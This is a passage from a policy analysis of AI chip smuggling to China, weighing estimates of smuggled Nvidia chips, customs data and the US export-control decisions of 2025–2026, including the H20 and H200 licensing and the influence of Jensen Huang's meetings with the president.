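| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

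For 2024, the only year that both cover, Epoch's estimate and Grunewald and Fist's differ by only 33,000 chips. This agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, because all three estimates use the same assumptions about Chinese vendors and would all be wrong if those assumptions were. The estimates can also change quickly. News of the Supermicro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 chips.

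Customs statistics offer a check independent of prosecutors and reporters. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers would produce this kind of gap if they lied to customs in Malaysia but told the truth in China, where the chips are legal. At the price in the Houston case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy almost 140,000 H100s, or fewer of the newer chips. That is under a third of the 466,000 chips in Epoch's central estimate, but Malaysia is only one of the smuggling routes.

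However, Nanos, Patel and Sherman point out in *No Red Flags* (2026) that countries' trade figures rarely match and that the customs category includes ordinary servers. They still think much of the trade is in AI chips, because the Malaysian and Indonesian figures imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than a normal server costs.

### How large a share of China's computing power?

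ChinaTalk also estimated China's other sources of AI computing power, in the same unit:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
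| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of the computing power inside China. The share would be 18 per cent at the low end of Epoch's range and 54 per cent at the high end. Even at the low end, smuggling supplied well over half as much computing power as all of China's legal purchases.

Counting in H100-equivalents makes legal sales look smaller than they were. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 calculates slowly. But ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running finished models. Smuggled chips therefore probably made up a larger share of China's capacity for training models than of its capacity for running them.

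Grunewald and Fist made that distinction for 2024, and their shares were much lower, with medians of 10 per cent for training and 6 per cent for running models. One reason is that Epoch's third also covers 2025, when smuggling grew. Another is that Grunewald and Fist assumed Huawei could make 750,000 to 1.1 million 910C chips from the silicon it had obtained from TSMC. ChinaTalk, using Epoch's later data, put Huawei's entire output of that chip at 650,000. Assuming a larger domestic supply makes the same number of smuggled chips a smaller share.

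The 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China were only about 3 per cent of the global total, or roughly what the American company xAI had on its own. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips. Supporters of enforcement can fairly argue that smuggling may provide a third of China's computing power, while their opponents can reply that stopping it would hardly change the already very large American lead.

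Rented chips were the largest source of supply in ChinaTalk's estimate. Renting them was broadly legal in 2025, so even perfect enforcement against smuggling would not have reduced that supply.

### Why another case changes so little

A better estimate would not settle the policy argument. If the true figure is near 290,000, the controls have kept out most of the chips that China wanted, and most of the illegal trade has already led to an indictment or an investigation. That would strengthen the case for the controls, but it would leave less smuggling for location checks to detect. If the figure is near 1.6 million, location checks could achieve far more, but one could also reasonably doubt that BIS could ever control such a large trade.

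A new smuggling case is even less help, because people who think the controls are valuable but poorly enforced and people who think the controls are futile both expect smugglers to get caught from time to time. A short calculation shows how little such a case should change anyone's mind.

Suppose an undecided senator gives each reading a 50 per cent chance of being right. The senator thinks a large new case within a year is 95 per cent likely if the enforcement reading is right and 90 per cent likely if the loosening reading is right. All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. Prosecutors then announce a large case. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the enforcement reading is right becomes

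(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475 ÷ 0.925 ≈ 51 per cent.

Ten such cases would raise the chance that the enforcement reading is right to 63 per cent if they were independent, but they would not be, since one decision to hire more agents can lead to several prosecutions. If the senator instead learned one fact that was 60 per cent likely under the enforcement reading and 20 per cent likely under the loosening reading, the chance would rise from 50 to 75 per cent, more than it would after ten independent cases.

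Smuggling cases are much better evidence on the narrower question of whether chips were leaking at all. If hardly any were, as Huang suggested in May 2025, a guilty plea over H100s that had reached Hong Kong would have been quite surprising. The Houston case was therefore a good reason to stop believing Huang's denial, but it did little to show that location checks were preferable to legal sales.

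The number of cases also depends on how hard officials look. In 2025, under American pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reported that customs officers seized 72 servers declared as computer components in June 2026. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported another seizure in October. The same shipments might have gone unnoticed before the permit rule, so these seizures cannot show that smuggling through Malaysia was increasing.

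Seizures can even rise while smuggling falls. If smugglers send 200 shipments a year and officials catch 5 per cent, they make 10 seizures. If better policing then deters half the shipments and officials catch 15 per cent of the remaining 100, they make 15. Seizures have risen by half, but the number of shipments that got through has fallen from 190 to 85.

Skilled smuggling, by contrast, makes the figures too low. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen of CSIS described smugglers who heard that an inspection was coming and copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines. An inspector who checked only the serial numbers would have found nothing wrong. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found diverted chips in six months of government records, but could count only those the records explicitly mentioned.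 It concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the real volume.

### Prices, training hardware and legal sales

The two camps disagree about how much Chinese developers lose without American chips and how easily they can replace those chips. Some evidence is directly relevant to this disagreement.

Chip prices in China indicate demand only if the supply is also known. A high price suggests that chips are scarce and that buyers have no good substitute. A low price could mean that Huawei's chips are nearly as good, or that smugglers are bringing in plenty of Nvidia's. In mid-2025 one Chinese distributor compared the trade to a seafood market and said "There's no shortage", according to the *Financial Times* investigation, republished as *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. A low price is therefore weak evidence that nobody wanted American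 chips.

Reported markups on smuggled chips vary. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, while Epoch AI allows for prices 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. They differ partly over what a legal buyer would have paid. In three large deals on Epoch's list, the Chinese price works out at roughly $50,000 per H100, but Epoch's figures for the original cost imply a markup of 28 per cent in one deal and about 100 per cent in another. A buyer who pays double gets half as many chips for the same money, so the controls had some effect even on companies that evaded them.

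The hardware used to train Chinese models is stronger evidence that Chinese chips can't easily replace foreign ones. Grunewald and Fist reported that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by early 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. The count covers only models whose hardware was public. Developers have more reason to publicize success with Huawei's chips than to disclose smuggled ones, so the true share of models trained on Chinese chips may have been even lower. But many of the other 20 models may have used chips that Nvidia sold legally, and the count ends before most of Huawei's growth.

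A newer method looks for evidence in the models themselves instead of relying on what developers disclose. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) describes how Will DePue recovered these traces from published models and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. DePue confirmed the match on actual Blackwell chips for two of the six.

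The traces show which hardware created the starting numbers, and the developers probably used the same kind for the rest of the training. The traces cannot show where the chips were. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) notes that the companies may have used data centres abroad, so DePue's finding is weak evidence of smuggling. It is much better evidence of what developers prefer, because four leading Chinese companies apparently moved to a newer generation of American chips even as Huawei increased its output.

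Washington has changed the rules several times, but it is still hard to tell whether legal sales reduce smuggling. Allen heard from people in the industry that large-scale smuggling was under way by early 2024, a few months after BIS banned the H800. The ban may have created the trade, but demand for AI chips was also growing quickly everywhere in those months, and few journalists had looked for smugglers earlier.

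When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall at first, according to Epoch. Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Epoch could not tell whether smuggling recovered. In December 2025 Washington agreed to sales of the better H200, yet Nanos and colleagues found that the average price of servers going to China through Southeast Asia rose sharply in 2026, which suggests that more of them were AI servers. This is weak evidence against the theory that legal sales replace smuggling, because Blackwell chips remained illegal and few H200s had arrived legally. Grunewald estimated in November that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China under the new licences.

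Even a successful test would not by itself justify selling more chips. If Nvidia sold 500,000 chips legally and smuggling fell by 200,000 as a result, there would be less crime, but China would have 300,000 more chips. People who want to slow China's AI companies would consider that a failure, while those who mainly want Chinese developers to depend on Nvidia would consider it a success.

### Does smuggling disprove the substitution argument?

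Supporters of the controls can use the smuggling figures to dispute Huang's claim that Chinese companies will use their own chips. If companies pay extra for hundreds of thousands of chips that come without Nvidia's support, domestic suppliers are evidently not meeting their needs. Grunewald and Fist gave a technical reason for this, estimating that the best banned chip was two to three times as good for training as the best Chinese one.

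This is convincing about the present, and counting smuggled chips even changes which company was ahead in China. In April 2026 Epoch AI wrote that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, but its totals did not yet include smuggled chips. By ChinaTalk's figures, Huawei had supplied about 700,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia had legally sold about 440,000. Adding even the lowest figure in Epoch's range for smuggled chips, 290,000, puts Nvidia narrowly ahead.

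But companies can smuggle now and switch to Chinese chips later. A developer in a hurry will take the best chip it can get this year, while Huawei spends revenue from other customers on catching up. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost if they have to. Smuggling in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese developers will buy in 2030.

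Companies' responses when smuggling became harder are more informative. People in the industry said in mid-2025 that American pressure was already making smuggling harder, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Some developers had replaced American chips with domestic ones. Others took their data to Southeast Asia and the Middle East and used American chips there. As long as they could do that, stricter enforcement against smuggling did not force them to choose Huawei.

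Smuggling may also slow the substitution that Huang warned about. A developer with smuggled Nvidia chips keeps writing code for CUDA and does not help Huawei find the faults in its software. If BIS stopped the smuggling and also cut off access to rented chips, more developers would have to make Huawei's chips work. Supporters of enforcement could accept this in exchange for an immediate shortage, but the substitution argument still becomes stronger as enforcement improves. A fall in the price of smuggled Nvidia chips, while neither smuggling nor legal sales were increasing, would be a sign that developers had begun to switch.

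## What US policy did in 2025, decision by decision

In 2025 the US government made about a dozen decisions on selling AI chips, pursuing smugglers and tracking exported hardware without waiting for better figures on smuggling, and it reversed some of them within months. The official texts and announcements contain officials' stated reasons, which may not have been their only motives.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

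The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule kept China cut off, exempted 18 allies and capped exports to about 120 other countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that the rule set security requirements for storing advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced compute resources* page describes the rule's aim as "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI".

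One purpose of the rule was to prevent diversion, and a cap does this crudely. A country that can import only 50,000 chips cannot pass 200,000 on to China, even if its customs enforcement is weak. The rule fits the enforcement reading, although it would have limited honest buyers as much as smugglers.

On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It did not claim that the controls on China had failed or were helping Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, promised to share American technology with trusted countries "while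 keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries".

BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. One warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, another dealt with letting Chinese developers use American chips for their models, and the last advised exporters on how to recognise diversion. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS stressed its "catch-all" controls, under which an exporter may need a licence because of what it knows about how a customer will use a chip.

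Such guidance helps careful companies and makes it harder for careless ones to plead ignorance, but it does little to stop a seller who knowingly takes part in smuggling. BIS had dropped a limit that would have applied whether or not anyone noticed something suspicious, and now relied on companies to notice. It promised a replacement rule but did not publish one in 2025.

### The H20: a ban, a reversal and a 15 per cent share

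On 9 April the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and on 14 April it told the company the requirement would last indefinitely. Officials informed Nvidia directly instead of publishing a rule, so the details come from the company's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld) reported that the Commerce Department also restricted the MI308, a competing chip from the American company AMD.

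The H20 calculates slowly but exchanges data quickly, which helps when thousands of chips work together. BIS had dropped link speed from its criteria in 2023. The new requirement brought it back and covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two.

In the April decision, officials were worried about diversion within China rather than smuggling into it. Nvidia could lawfully ship the H20 to China, but they feared that a chip bought for an ordinary company would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A location check that shows only which country a chip is in would not detect that move. The decision therefore fits the case for restricting sales better than the case for building enforcement into the hardware.

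In mid-July Nvidia announced on its blog that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of licences. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang repeated the news on Chinese state television. The licence requirement stayed in force, but the government was now willing to grant licences, a position it could reverse without notice.

Howard Lutnick and David Sacks defended the reversal with the substitution argument, which makes it the clearest example in 2025 of officials using the case for looser controls to explain a decision. Their defence did not address the concern about supercomputers, because an H20 that arrived in August could end up in a supercomputer as easily as one that arrived in March.

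BIS granted the first licences in August, and officials told Nvidia they expected the government to receive 15 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia said on its *NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent was nevertheless presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies with sensitive technology to sell, according to Fortune (2025).

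Taking 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to China fits neither reading. It does not help BIS find out who has a chip, and it makes it harder for Nvidia to compete with Huawei. To earn as much per chip as before, Nvidia would have to raise its price by about 18 per cent (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). If it kept the old price, it would have less money for research, which sales to China were supposed to help pay for.

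Nvidia said in August that it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased. By late October it had earned only about $50 million under the licences, according to Game Industry Library's *Nvidia 10-Q Q3 FY2025* (2025). A 15 per cent share of that would be only about $7.5 million.

### Location checks in the AI Action Plan

On 23 July, nine days after Nvidia's announcement about the H20, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. It recommended that Commerce Department and White House officials work with industry to explore location verification, to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. It also recommended that Commerce work with the intelligence agencies and check more buyers in countries where the risk of diversion was high, especially where BIS had no officer. Malaysia and Thailand both fitted that description.

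This was the closest the administration came in 2025 to the argument behind the Chip Security Act, but the plan's recommendation was only to explore, with no binding requirement or deadline. It shows that the White House was concerned about diversion less than two weeks after reopening H20 sales, so the reopening is unlikely to mean that officials believed Huang's denial of smuggling.

### A rule on subsidiaries that lasted six weeks

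On 29 September BIS tightened a different control, the Entity List, which is a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. A blacklisted company could often get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms, counting their stakes together, so stakes of 30 and 25 per cent held by two such firms would be enough.

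The administration suspended the rule for a year from 10 November under a trade truce that President Trump and Xi Jinping had reached in South Korea. As part of the truce, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need. US officials gave the truce as their reason for suspending the rule and did not argue that blacklisted firms had stopped using subsidiaries.

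The suspension weakened enforcement overall but made less difference to AI chips, because companies with Chinese parents already needed a licence for them, wherever the company was located and whether or not its parent was on the Entity List. The rule would have mattered more for less advanced goods that an unlisted subsidiary could buy freely. Supporters of stricter enforcement could still reasonably worry that Washington had made a measure against evasion negotiable in trade talks.

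### The GAIN AI Act

Congress considered its own restriction, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate included the act in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, but House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final text released on 7 December.

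The proposal was mostly about scarcity, not diversion. Its supporters wanted American start-ups and universities to get chips before Chinese companies did. A chip seller could have complied with it and still supplied a front company in Malaysia. Its omission did not set back efforts against smuggling, but it removed a possible obstacle to sales one day before the president announced a much bigger relaxation of controls.

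### Two announcements on 8 December

The Justice Department presented Operation Gatekeeper, its case about smuggled H100s and H200s, at a press conference in Houston. *Operation Gatekeeper* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, lists an enforcement agent from BIS among the participants. BIS would soon have to write the rule for selling H200s to China. President Trump announced those sales on social media later that day. Bloomberg Tax reports that the announcement came hours after the press conference, while the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Feds Bust Ring Smuggling Next-Gen Chips To China* reports that it came less than an hour after.

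The timing was probably a coincidence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, agents had arrested one defendant on 28 November and the other on 3 December, so prosecutors had good reason to announce the case then. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reports that the president's decision ended weeks of discussion with advisers.

Trump wrote in a post that Nvidia could ship H200s to approved customers in China and that the government would receive 25 per cent. He cited American jobs, manufacturing and money for taxpayers as benefits, according to Fortune (2025). The Express Tribune (2025) also quotes his promise to "protect National Security" and keep America's lead in AI. Blackwell chips and their successors, Rubin, remained off limits. The post did not mention smuggling or Huawei.

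The two announcements are legally compatible because the new permission does not cover earlier exports. In CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council official, explained that even someone who favours some sales should want smugglers prosecuted, because smuggled chips "disappear into unknown end-uses". Greg Kehoe, the US attorney responsible for the Florida smuggling case, similarly said in Fox 13's *Weeks after Tampa indictments over AI chip smuggling, Trump authorizes exports* that what matters is what a licence is for and who receives the goods.

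These are good answers if the danger depends on who has the chip. But Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, had made a broader claim, that the country that controlled these chips would control AI, and that the country that controlled AI "will control the future". A licensed H200 is as fast as a smuggled one, so if Ganjei was right, 100,000 licensed H200s would do far more for China than the 1,776 H100s that Epoch AI thinks the Houston smugglers delivered.

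Eight Democratic senators made roughly this objection, calling the H200 "vastly more capable than anything China can make". Mark Warner, another Democratic senator, called the administration's approach "haphazard and transactional". But he also thought the contest would depend on whose chips, tools and cloud services attracted the most developers worldwide, which is close to the White House's measure of success.

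Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg Tax that the government was "sending mixed messages about the importance of these export controls". Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors call a licensing officer to testify that the president's later comments had not changed the rules in force at the time.

### The rule that carried out the H200 decision

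The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the president's decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, it had reviewed applications to sell H200s in China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review.

The new policy covers chips with a performance score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second that were already on sale in the United States. Under the 2023 rule, a chip with a score of 4,800 or more needs a full licence, so BIS would now consider chips with more than four times that score. The H100 also falls below the new limits. Companies could therefore apply to sell both models in the Gatekeeper case.

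An applicant must make nine certifications, several of which concern supply. Exports to China must not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them. The GAIN AI Act would have imposed similar requirements, but BIS can change a rule more easily than Congress can change a law.

The total computing power of a product that a seller ships to China also may not exceed half the total it has shipped of that product to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold 800,000 H200s for use in America, it could send up to 400,000 to China. The count starts when the product first went on sale, so a seller can immediately export a large number of a chip that has sold well in the United States for years.

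BIS said that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That aim is much looser than the 10 per cent ceiling the House Select Committee had proposed in August, and it would do little to reassure companies that mainly feared Chinese competition in AI.

The conditions on users are stricter. The chips must not go to military or weapons users, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely. The applicant must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other countries. A cloud company that receives the chips needs BIS's approval to share the weights of a model trained on them with anyone not named in the application.

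An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States. The test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claims, but it cannot show what happens to them afterwards, and the rule does not require a location check. BIS uses the word "divert" in the rule only when discussing factory capacity.

The missing location check matters less than it may seem because these chips are supposed to be in China. A country-level check might detect a chip that had gone on to Russia, but not one that had moved from Alibaba to an army laboratory. BIS reserved the right to verify the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. In practice it would have to rely on inspections and records, and it already had too few people for that work.

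The rule is stricter about third countries. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the presumption of denial still applies to chips that reach China from anywhere other than the United States. It also applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. On paper, Tencent could now get an H200 more easily in Shenzhen than in Singapore. These restrictions keep the legal trade away from the countries that smugglers had been using.

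The requirement to test the chips in the United States also gives the government a way to collect its 25 per cent, which the rule does not mention. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs at the same time on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must be imported for testing before they go to China, and the government can charge the tariff when they arrive. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a tariff on imports is easier to defend than a direct share of sales would have been. According to JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, the two measures together ensure that the government benefits financially from the sales.

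The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) (2026) quoted Kessler in its press release as saying that H200 sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This echoes the White House's hope that foreign developers would stay with American technology. The rule does not mention Huawei. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, although Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that Sacks had already said China was "rejecting" the chip.

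### Sales, prosecution and hardware

BIS received more money for enforcement while the administration was loosening restrictions on chip sales. By 2026 its enforcement budget had grown by 42 per cent and the number of enforcement positions by 21 per cent. The table lists this increase and the other main decisions.

| Date | Decision | Main reason officials gave | Was diversion mentioned? | Closest reading |
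|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Spreading AI securely | Yes | Enforcement |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers | Yes, inside China | Enforcement, but through limits on sales |
| May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule dropped | Innovation, red tape, diplomacy | Not as a reason | Neither |
| May 2025 | New guidance for exporters | Protecting supply chains | Yes | Enforcement |
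| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Keeping Chinese developers on American technology | No | Loosening |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Keeping chips out of countries of concern | Yes | Enforcement |
| August 2025 | 15 per cent share of H20 revenue | No published rule | No | Neither |
| November 2025 | Rule on subsidiaries suspended | Trade truce with China | No | Neither, though it weakened enforcement |
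| December 2025 | GAIN AI Act left out of the NDAA | None in the bill | No | Loosening in effect |
| 8 December 2025 | Operation Gatekeeper announced | National security | Yes | Enforcement |
| 8 December 2025 | H200 sales allowed | Jobs, manufacturing, taxpayers | No | Loosening |
| January 2026 | H200 rule | American leadership in AI | Only of factory capacity | Loosening, with conditions |
| 2025 to 2026 | More money for BIS enforcement | Too few staff and resources | Yes | Enforcement |

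On sales policy, advocates of looser controls gained the most. At the start of 2025, the H20 was the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy. A year later, Nvidia could apply to sell the H200, which calculates six or seven times as fast. Supporters of the controls kept the ban on Blackwell chips. Officials justified the sales by citing benefits to American business and technology, and did not cite smuggling as proof that the controls had failed.

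Prosecutors did what supporters of enforcement wanted, and the U.S. Department of Justice was still bringing new smuggling cases in October 2026. These cases are weak evidence of which reading the administration believed, because a government that wanted to sell every chip under licence would still prosecute people who avoided the licences. The larger budget is better evidence, because an administration that considered enforcement hopeless would have had little reason to ask for it.

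Supporters of hardware mandates got a recommendation but no requirement. Congress did not pass the Chip Security Act in 2025. BIS could have made location checks a condition of licences for countries such as Malaysia without waiting for Congress, but it published no rule doing so.

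## What decided the outcome in 2025

In the second half of 2025 the Trump administration reopened sales of the H20 and then approved the H200, although new smuggling cases kept appearing. Six explanations are plausible. Officials may have acted on the evidence of diversion, or they may have believed the substitution argument. Nvidia may have won them over through its access to the president. The administration may have used chips to bargain for Chinese rare earths. The president could loosen controls alone, while Congress had to pass a law to tighten them. The officials who ran enforcement may have controlled what everyone else knew about smuggling.

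Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different timing for the decisions. The table lists five decisions and what else was happening around the time of each.

| Decision in 2025 | Smuggling news | Huang's contact with Trump | Trade talks with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April: H20 needs a licence | Singapore charges six weeks before; House report on DeepSeek a week after | Donors' dinner beforehand | China restricted seven rare earths on 4 April |
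| 14 July: H20 sales to resume | *Financial Times* report ten days after | White House meeting days before | Agreement in London a month before |
| 8 August: first H20 licences | *Financial Times* report two weeks before; California arrests that week | Meeting two days before | Truce extended three days after |
| 10 November: rule on subsidiaries suspended | Florida case ten days after | No known connection | Truce agreed on 30 October |
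| 8 December: H200 sales approved | Houston case the same day | White House meeting five days before | Five weeks after the truce |

### The evidence of diversion

Evidence of smuggling does not seem to have driven sales policy, because the government loosened restrictions soon after the big disclosures. BIS began granting H20 licences two weeks after the *Financial Times* reported that a billion dollars' worth of chips had been smuggled, and Trump approved H200 sales less than three weeks after the Florida case became public. The April licence requirement is better evidence that concern about smuggling affected policy, because the government cited possible diversion to a Chinese supercomputer. But that decision came before the House report on DeepSeek, and it concerned a chip that nobody had needed to smuggle because it could be sold to China without a licence.

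The evidence of smuggling probably had more influence on enforcement. BIS asked for more money for enforcement and got some. Officials could therefore take smuggling seriously without concluding that Nvidia should sell less.

In December 2025, White House spokesman Kush Desai said that licensed exports to vetted customers were different from smuggled chips sold to unknown buyers, according to YAC News' *Trump approved Nvidia China chip sales after intelligence warning* (2026). The article, from an activist news site, draws on public filings and other outlets' reporting.

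The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) that people who agree on the facts of a problem may still fight over its cause, because whoever is blamed usually has to change. Desai blamed smugglers, who break the law on purpose, so the remedy was to arrest them. Supporters of the Chip Security Act also blamed companies that did not check where their products went, so they wanted to make them check. Jensen Huang blamed the government for unintentionally strengthening Huawei, so he wanted it to relax the controls.

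An official who shared Desai's view could believe every allegation in the Houston case and still approve sales of the H200. The approval therefore shows only that the evidence did not determine what Nvidia could sell, not that officials doubted it.

Smuggling cases were also badly suited to forcing the government to act. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) describes how a "focusing event" can push a neglected problem onto the political agenda. Such an event is sudden, fairly rare and harmful. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time, so officials cannot prepare a response or choose when the news comes out.

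Officials knew about the Houston case months before the public did. Agents intercepted part of Alan Hao Hsu's second order in February 2025 and Hsu pleaded guilty in October, but the case became public only in December. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January came much closer to Birkland's description of a focusing event, because everyone learned of it at the same time. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. But people could attribute R1 to smuggled chips, to chips that Nvidia had sold legally or to good Chinese engineering, so it did not favour any one remedy.

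### Fear of Huawei

Lutnick and Sacks both used the substitution argument to defend H20 sales in July. Their use of it is direct evidence that the argument mattered, though officials also choose justifications after deciding. A better test is whether they became more willing to sell as they came to think Huawei was stronger.

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, though he warned that China was catching up quickly. That was about a ninth of the estimated Chinese demand for the H20. If the White House accepted Kessler's figure, a belief that Huawei had already met that demand cannot explain why it reopened H20 sales a month later. The White House could still have feared what Huawei would make in a few years.

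The evidence for December is better. Bloomberg reported that Trump approved the H200 after concluding that the sale carried less risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Bloomberg's only cited source for this was an unnamed person familiar with the discussions, and Trump's announcement did not mention Huawei. But it would explain why he allowed the H200 and kept the ban on Blackwell, which was too far ahead of Chinese chips to fit Lutnick's rule.

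The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Lutnick, secretary of state Marco Rubio and trade representative Jamieson Greer had all opposed Blackwell sales before Trump met Xi Jinping in October. Because Lutnick had defended the H20 sales, his opposition suggests that he, at least, treated the substitution argument as a reason to limit sales as well as to allow them.

The argument cannot explain why policy changed between April and July, since Lutnick and Sacks already held their positions when the government restricted the H20. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) may help explain the delay. Kingdon found that proposals often wait until officials recognise a problem, someone has a solution ready, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. This "policy window" may close quickly, so people who have long promoted a solution try to be ready for it.

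By May 2025, Huang's solution was to let Nvidia sell chips to China. The trade talks in June gave the White House a political reason to accept it. Supporters of location checks also had a recognised problem to address and a finished bill in May, but they had no comparable political opportunity.

Kingdon's account is helpful here, but it is easy to apply after the fact, because people can look back at almost any decision and conclude that a policy window was open. It would be more convincing if someone had used it in May to predict the July reversal.

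### Huang's access to the president

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had rarely visited Washington before 2025. As the new administration considered banning the company's sales to China, he attended a donors' dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, and argued against a ban. The government still restricted the H20 chip in April. On 14 April Nvidia announced plans for up to $500 billion of American AI infrastructure with its manufacturing partners, but the restriction stayed in place.

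Huang had more success in the summer. He met Trump at the White House in July, days before Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume. They met again in August, and BIS began issuing the licences two days later. Trump said publicly that he had asked for 20 per cent of the revenue and that Huang had talked him down to 15. Because Trump was the other party to the negotiation, his account is good evidence that Huang influenced the terms. Huang saw Trump again on 3 December, five days before the H200 announcement.

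By a rough calculation, this timing would be unlikely if the meetings had nothing to do with the decisions. If Huang met Trump ten times in 2025, always at least a week apart, the weeks after those meetings would cover 70 days, or 19 per cent of the year. The chance that all three decisions to loosen chip sales would fall in those weeks would then be 0.19 × 0.19 × 0.19, or less than 1 per cent.

However, the July and August decisions were two stages of one deal, so it is fairer to count them as one. That leaves two decisions and raises the chance to almost 4 per cent. Companies also ask for meetings when a decision is near. If the White House had already decided, Huang may have gone there to hear the news or negotiate the price.

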